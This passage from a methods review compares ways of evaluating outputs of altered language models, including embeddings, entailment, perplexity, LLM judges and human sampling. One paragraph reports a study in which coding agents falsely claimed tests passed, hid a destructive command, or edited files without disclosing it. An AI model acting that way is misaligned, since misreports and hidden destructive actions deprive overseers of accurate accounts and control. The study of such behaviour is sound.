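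A poorly designed test can also make embeddings look worse than they are. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but rephrase it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's examples, a typical reversal shared 72% of its vocabulary with the original, and a complete rewrite shared 6%. Frias tested nine encoder set-ups on two tasks with pairs like these, and in 13 of the 18 comparisons every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every faithful rewrite. When reversals and paraphrases had equal word overlap, the two strongest encoders distinguished them with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90. There were only ten pairs of each kind, but good encoders seem to contain some information about reversals, which differences in wording obscure in ordinary text.

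Retraining can make an encoder more sensitive to particular changes. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) does this for negation and hedging, using training examples from an LLM. *Focus On Facts* (2026) trains an encoder to give high similarity only to texts that express the same facts. But on a standard collection of sentence pairs, this training narrowed the similarity gap between agreeing and contradictory pairs from 0.22 to 0.08. In many of the agreeing pairs, one sentence leaves out some of the other's facts, and a similarity score isn't designed to capture that relation.

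### Entailment models

One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" entails "A person is reaching up", but the reverse doesn't hold, because the second sentence doesn't mention the shirt. *Focus On Facts* writes the condition as

F(T₂) ⊆ F(T₁)

where F(T) is the set of facts that text T expresses. Cosine similarity can't represent this, since it is the same in both directions.

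An *entailment model* is a classifier trained on labelled pairs of sentences. It takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Running it in both directions helps describe a change. Suppose a model should convey that the boy pushes the girl and she falls on the grass, but a lesion reduces its answer to "The boy pushes the girl". The full sentence entails the short one but not the reverse, which suggests that content is missing. The opposite pattern suggests that the model added content.

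Studies combine the two directions of entailment according to their purpose. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) needs reworded questions that mean exactly the same as the originals, so it keeps a rewording only if a named public entailment model scores it above 0.75 in both directions and LLM judges also accept it. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) uses the higher of the two scores because an explanation only has to be compatible with an accepted meaning. An answer that had lost half its content could pass this second test.

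In *LexFlip*, two-way entailment was far more sensitive to reversals than embeddings. Reversing a sentence moved the score by 67% of the range, and the measure ranked 93.3% of the items correctly. The same model gave a sentence paired with itself an average score of only about 0.78, so a cut-off that seems lenient could reject exact copies. Scoring each text against itself before the study starts reveals this problem.

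Frias's results are less encouraging. An entailment model reached an AUC of 0.83 on one set of rewritten instructions but 0.53, about chance, on a second set from a separate writing session. The second set had only 40 items, so the 95% interval for that result is wide, from 0.36 to 0.71. Frias's task was also harder than the *LexFlip* comparisons, because the model had to distinguish reversals from faithful rewrites rather than from exact copies and unrelated sentences. Frias's test is the closer match for a study of damaged models, where correct answers vary in wording.

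A correct contradiction verdict shows that two texts conflict, but not whether the new one is false. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) used an entailment model to check edited summaries against the originals. When an edit added negations, the model reported more contradictions, as it should. A person would have had to check each negated statement against the source document to find out whether the new summary was false.

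### Likelihood under a fixed reference model

A language model can also measure how predictable a text is. The usual figure is *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N]

Each p is the probability that the reference model gives to a token given the tokens before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely choices. The reference model has to be the same for every condition. A damaged model can't serve as its own reference, because the lesion changes its probabilities as well as its text.

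Perplexity can reveal a shift in style that readers may find hard to identify. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three systems rewrite personal stories and measured perplexity before and after with a small version of GPT-2. The originals averaged 22.8. Rewriting lowered the average to 17.7 for GPT-5.4, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rewritten stories were more predictable to GPT-2, which a reader might consider an improvement or a loss.

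For some qualities, perplexity has matched human ratings more closely than an LLM judge's scores have. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on eight datasets with human ratings, using models from 2024 and earlier. On criteria about writing quality, perplexity correlated with human ratings at 0.51 and prompted judges at 0.44. But when people rated whether a reply in a conversation was grounded in the given facts, the perplexity of Llama 3 70B correlated with their ratings at only 0.08, compared with about 0.30 for the same model used as a judge. A fluent false statement can still be very predictable, and *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about invented facts.

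Loops are a more serious problem for lesion studies, since a language model soon assigns a high probability to each repetition. Suppose the first ten tokens of a 100-token output have a probability of 0.05 each, and the other 90 belong to a loop and have a probability of 0.99 each. The perplexity is about 1.4, compared with 20 if every token had a probability of 0.05. A few such outputs can hide damage in the rest. If one output in ten loops like this and the other nine worsen from 20 to 31.5, the overall perplexity is 23, only 1.15 times the normal value.

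*Perturbation, Not Provenance* (Pletenev, 2026) reports a real case with the same ratio. The study tested whether steering two small models leaves a detectable mark in their text, and treated perplexity up to about 1.15 times normal as acceptable. One setting for Qwen3-1.7B seemed to meet this limit, but one output in ten had collapsed into a loop. Pletenev added a counting rule that rejects a setting if more than 5% of its outputs are empty or have fewer than half of their 4-grams unique, which removed two Qwen settings. Milder steering had also lowered Qwen's perplexity, to between 0.72 and 0.90 times normal, because the wording became more generic. A fall in perplexity can therefore mean blander prose or a broken model, and a repetition count helps tell them apart.

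*Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) also found surprisingly low perplexity in looping text. *RangeSWA* (2026) therefore reports perplexity together with word entropy and 4-gram repetition, and for one of its models it excludes results with very low entropy when selecting the best score.

*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) measures coherence by the average log-probability of an output given its prompt. An off-topic answer should score low, but an answer that only copies the prompt would probably score well, so this measure should be reported with a copy rate.

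### Corroboration

If a judge finds a pattern, a researcher can check whether counts show it too. Gong and Wen did this for programs that repeatedly edit a prompt to make a model more accurate. They collected 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts, had GPT-4o rate every prompt on 12 properties, and computed 14 deterministic features. For each property, they compared how accuracy changed after edits that increased the property with how it changed after other edits, adjusting for the state of the earlier prompt.

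Gong and Wen report that the counts reproduced all four main patterns in the ratings. The table lists the comparisons they cite as evidence, in percentage points of accuracy. "Sequential" tasks involve steps in a fixed order, and "multi-hop" tasks combine several facts.

| GPT-4o rating | Matching count | Task | Effect, rating | Effect, count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Number of examples | Mathematics | +1.7 | +32.0 |
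| Worked examples | Number of examples | Sequential | −4.4 | −4.3 |
| Clarity | Unique-word ratio | Mathematics | −6.0 | −9.1 |
| Logical structure | Words such as "step" and "first" | Logic | +1.1 | +4.5 |
| Logical structure | Words such as "step" and "first" | Sequential | −1.3 | +7.5 |
| Logical structure | Words such as "step" and "first" | Multi-hop | −0.2 | −5.1 |
| Irrelevant information | Word count | Sequential | −6.0 | +9.7 |
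| Irrelevant information | Word count | Multi-hop | −2.7 | −6.0 |

Six of the eight pairs have the same sign. One of the two exceptions is the effect of irrelevant information on sequential tasks, one of only two rating effects that survived correction for multiple tests. Across all five task types, the signs agree in 11 of 19 comparisons, excluding one effect that rounds to zero, compared with the nine or ten expected by chance. Many of the effects are small enough for noise to change their sign, but "reproduced" is still too strong a word for these four patterns.

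The other rating effect that survived correction has better support. Edits that encouraged the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with a gain of 6.2 points on sequential tasks, and edits that added words about reasoning were associated with a gain of 6.4. The two effects have the same sign on all five types of task, partly because the two measures are so similar. GPT-4o's rating correlates at 0.69 with a count of words about reasoning.

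Gong and Wen acknowledge that both measures come from the same prompts. The measures also share accuracy results, so a chance rise in accuracy would appear in both analyses. Agreement between a count and a rating makes it less likely that a quirk of the judge created the pattern, but it doesn't replace testing on a new set of texts.

A second measure is most useful when it doesn't closely track the first. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that rewords text while trying to preserve its meaning. An LLM judge decided whether the original and reworded texts in 313 pairs meant the same thing. Embedding similarity correlated with the judge's verdicts, so it added little. *Edit distance*, which measures how many changes turn one text into the other, was almost unrelated to the verdicts. The service therefore reports edit distance beside the verdict to show that the judge wasn't simply approving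 texts that had hardly changed.

### Explaining a judge's preference

Counts can suggest why a judge preferred one text to another. In Zhou and Ackerman's study of strong appeals and promised outcomes, a panel of three LLM judges also compared the texts in pairs without knowing how the prompts differed. The table covers the texts written with the appeal or for the outcome that the model had ranked higher. It gives the share of decided pairs in which the judges preferred them and how many words longer they were.

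| Task | Appeal: preferred | Appeal: extra words | Outcome: preferred | Outcome: extra words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 84% | 17.0 | 50% | 0.3 |
| Grant abstracts | 81% | 14.4 | 54% | 4.7 |
| Incident reports | 81% | 66.4 | 53% | 1.6 |
| Translations | 62% | – | 48% | – |

The appeal also added about ten rare words per thousand in essays and grant abstracts. The promised outcomes had no clear effect on the judges' preferences. The counts support this result, since none of them changed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The extra 4.7 words in grant abstracts would have looked significant if Zhou and Ackerman had tested nothing else.

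The counts don't prove that the texts improved. The judges tended to prefer longer texts in these tasks, so the texts written with the appeal may have won partly because they were longer. The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the texts on specific qualities and adjusted the results for word count. In the adjusted results, essays written with the appeal still had deeper arguments, and incident reports written with it had more concrete action items.

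The judges preferred translations written with the appeal, but no counted feature met the study's criteria for a notable shift. Only the LLM-coded ratings of fluency and clear structure did. Outputs from prompts that called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61% of comparisons across the four tasks, but the only notable shift was in the share of rare words in essays. Many small changes in the same direction seem to have added up to a difference that the judges noticed.

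### Dividing the work

Researchers can also use each measure only for the questions it suits. Parikh's low-cost tests use exact matching for fixed replies and LLM coders for open conversations. For the conversations, people do only the parts that need judgement. A person reads a sample and writes definitions of the behaviours, and LLM coders from several companies apply them to every transcript. A person who can't see the coders' labels checks each definition on new transcripts before anyone uses it.

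A third method compares what an AI agent wrote with what it did. Parikh gave coding agents a small software project and a one-line instruction in a test environment that recorded every command and changed file. A script can then find runs where the agent reported that the tests passed but never ran any. Neither a count nor a judge could establish this from the report alone. In 18 runs, Google's Gemini CLI had five cases of making such a claim, hiding a destructive command, or editing files and saying almost nothing about it. Claude Code had two such cases, and most of the other agents had none.

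The fixed-reply and conversation tests cost a median of three cents per model, and the agent test cost about two dollars per set-up. Parikh notes that the agent results come from only three runs per scenario and that the tests use one wording for each behaviour.

*How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) tests whether two chat models change only their tone or also the organisation of their answers when told that a user is autistic, dyslexic or has ADHD. The 576 answers cover three conditions: no information about the user, a description of the user, and the description with explicit instructions on how to adapt.

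A script measured "surface" features, such as emoji and hedging words like "maybe", and "structural" features, such as headings and words per step. Two LLM judges scored six kinds of behaviour, most of them harmful, including advice to hide one's traits in order to seem normal.

| Measure | No information | Description only | Description and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings, compared with no information | – | +1.6 | +2.2 |
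| Length in tokens, compared with no information | – | +39 | +84 |
| Advice to hide traits, Claude (0 to 4) | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Advice to hide traits, GPT (0 to 4) | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The description alone made answers longer and added headings, but the harmful advice hardly changed. Only explicit instructions not to recommend hiding traits reduced it. Anyone relying on the counts would have seen that the models adapted their answers and might have assumed that the advice had improved too.

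Gupta and Buryi conclude that the change goes deeper than tone. The layout did change, but the instructions also asked for headings and short labelled sections, so part of the effect is the model following instructions. "Structural" features count formatting, so a model can change these counts by adding headings to the same advice.

The judges agreed well enough, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67, on only two of the six behaviours. For the other four, including stereotyping and talking down to the user, alpha was around zero or negative, and Gupta and Buryi treat those results as exploratory. The behaviours were also rare, which lowers alpha as it lowers kappa, so the figures don't show whether the judges would recognise a clear case. No people rated the answers, and Gupta and Buryi make no claim about what neurodivergent users would prefer.

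### One score from counts and a judge

Combining counts and LLM scores in one regression can also improve accuracy, as it did in Chikake and Mihailov's essay study. The researchers attribute part of the gain to essays at the bottom of the scale. They tested several LLM prompts on 198 essays, 33 at each score from 1 to 6, and no prompt gave any essay a 1. The weakest essays have faults that the counts measure, so the regression can correct the LLM's overly high scores.

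The gain depends on the number of human labels. The regression on counts alone agreed with human scores at 0.719 on the full collection, but only at 0.590 with 200 essays and 0.398 with 48. A lesion study with a few dozen labelled outputs would do better with two or three features chosen in advance than with 95. Adding more LLM criteria had little effect, with agreement rising from 0.753 with 13 sets of LLM scores to 0.765 with 70.

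The choice of rubric mattered more than the number of criteria. Prompts with the essay collection's own rubric reached 0.45 to 0.47 on the 198 essays, while three prompts with rubrics for language learners reached 0.21 to 0.25, mainly because they placed most essays in the upper middle of the scale. A combined score has a further drawback for research on changed models, since it can fall either because answers got shorter or because they got worse. The results should therefore include the separate parts as well.

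### Choosing what people read

Human readers are the most expensive part of a combined evaluation, and the other measures can help choose which texts they read. *SAJA* (Kola, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) has an LLM score a text on several qualities in one call, then trains a small model on 100 to 500 human labels to turn those scores into a verdict. On MT-Bench, the high-confidence verdicts covered 44% of the comparisons with 99.6% accuracy, and the rest were left for people. Without the trained model, the LLM judge was right 78% of the time.

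Kola and colleagues tested this on ordinary model outputs. A small model trained on such outputs may misclassify a new kind of damage with high confidence, as the October classifier did with the answer that repeated "ok." People should therefore also read some of the outputs that the automatic measures score as normal.

Suppose a repetition rule flags 100 of 1,000 outputs. A person reads 50 flagged outputs, chosen at random, and finds that 45 are useless. The person also reads 50 of the unflagged ones and finds two useless. The estimated number of useless outputs is

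100 × 45/50 + 900 × 2/50 = 90 + 36 = 126

Counting only the flags would have given 100. The estimate for the unflagged group is rough, since two in 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 14%, or 4 to 123 outputs. Reading more unflagged outputs would improve the estimate of the total much more than reading more flagged ones. The researcher has to repeat this for each condition, because a different lesion may cause failures that the rule misses more often.

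### Matching the measure to the question

*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) uses compression ratios and length to measure repetition and wordiness, but says that coherence and fluency may need human assessment. The table extends this division to the questions that come up when researchers alter a model, and lists the adequate measure that takes the least effort for each. It includes entailment models only as an option for detecting lost content, because their results vary so much between collections. It omits embeddings because they so often miss reversals in meaning.

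| Question | Cheapest adequate measure | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model collapsed into loops, punctuation or empty answers? | Length, share of letters and a repeated-phrase rule, applied to each output | Read some flagged outputs to find correct repetition or symbols, and some unflagged ones to find missed loops |
| Has the style shifted? | A few counts chosen in advance, with a paired or permutation test. Perplexity under a pinned model can be added if predictability matters | Read matched pairs to make sure that the counts' names describe the change |
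| Does the output follow explicit instructions? | One rule check per instruction, with a judge only where no rule can express the requirement | Read failures for harmless formatting differences, and passes for empty or useless answers |
| Has content been lost? | Exact match or program tests where these can settle correctness. Otherwise, a judge with a list of required facts, or two-way entailment against a reference answer | Label a random sample from every condition, including fluent outputs with normal counts |
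| Does the output show a clinical-style symptom? | A judge with a definition and examples of each symptom. Counts can support only the symptoms defined by form | Have at least two clinicians independently label outputs from the same study, and report agreement for each symptom |
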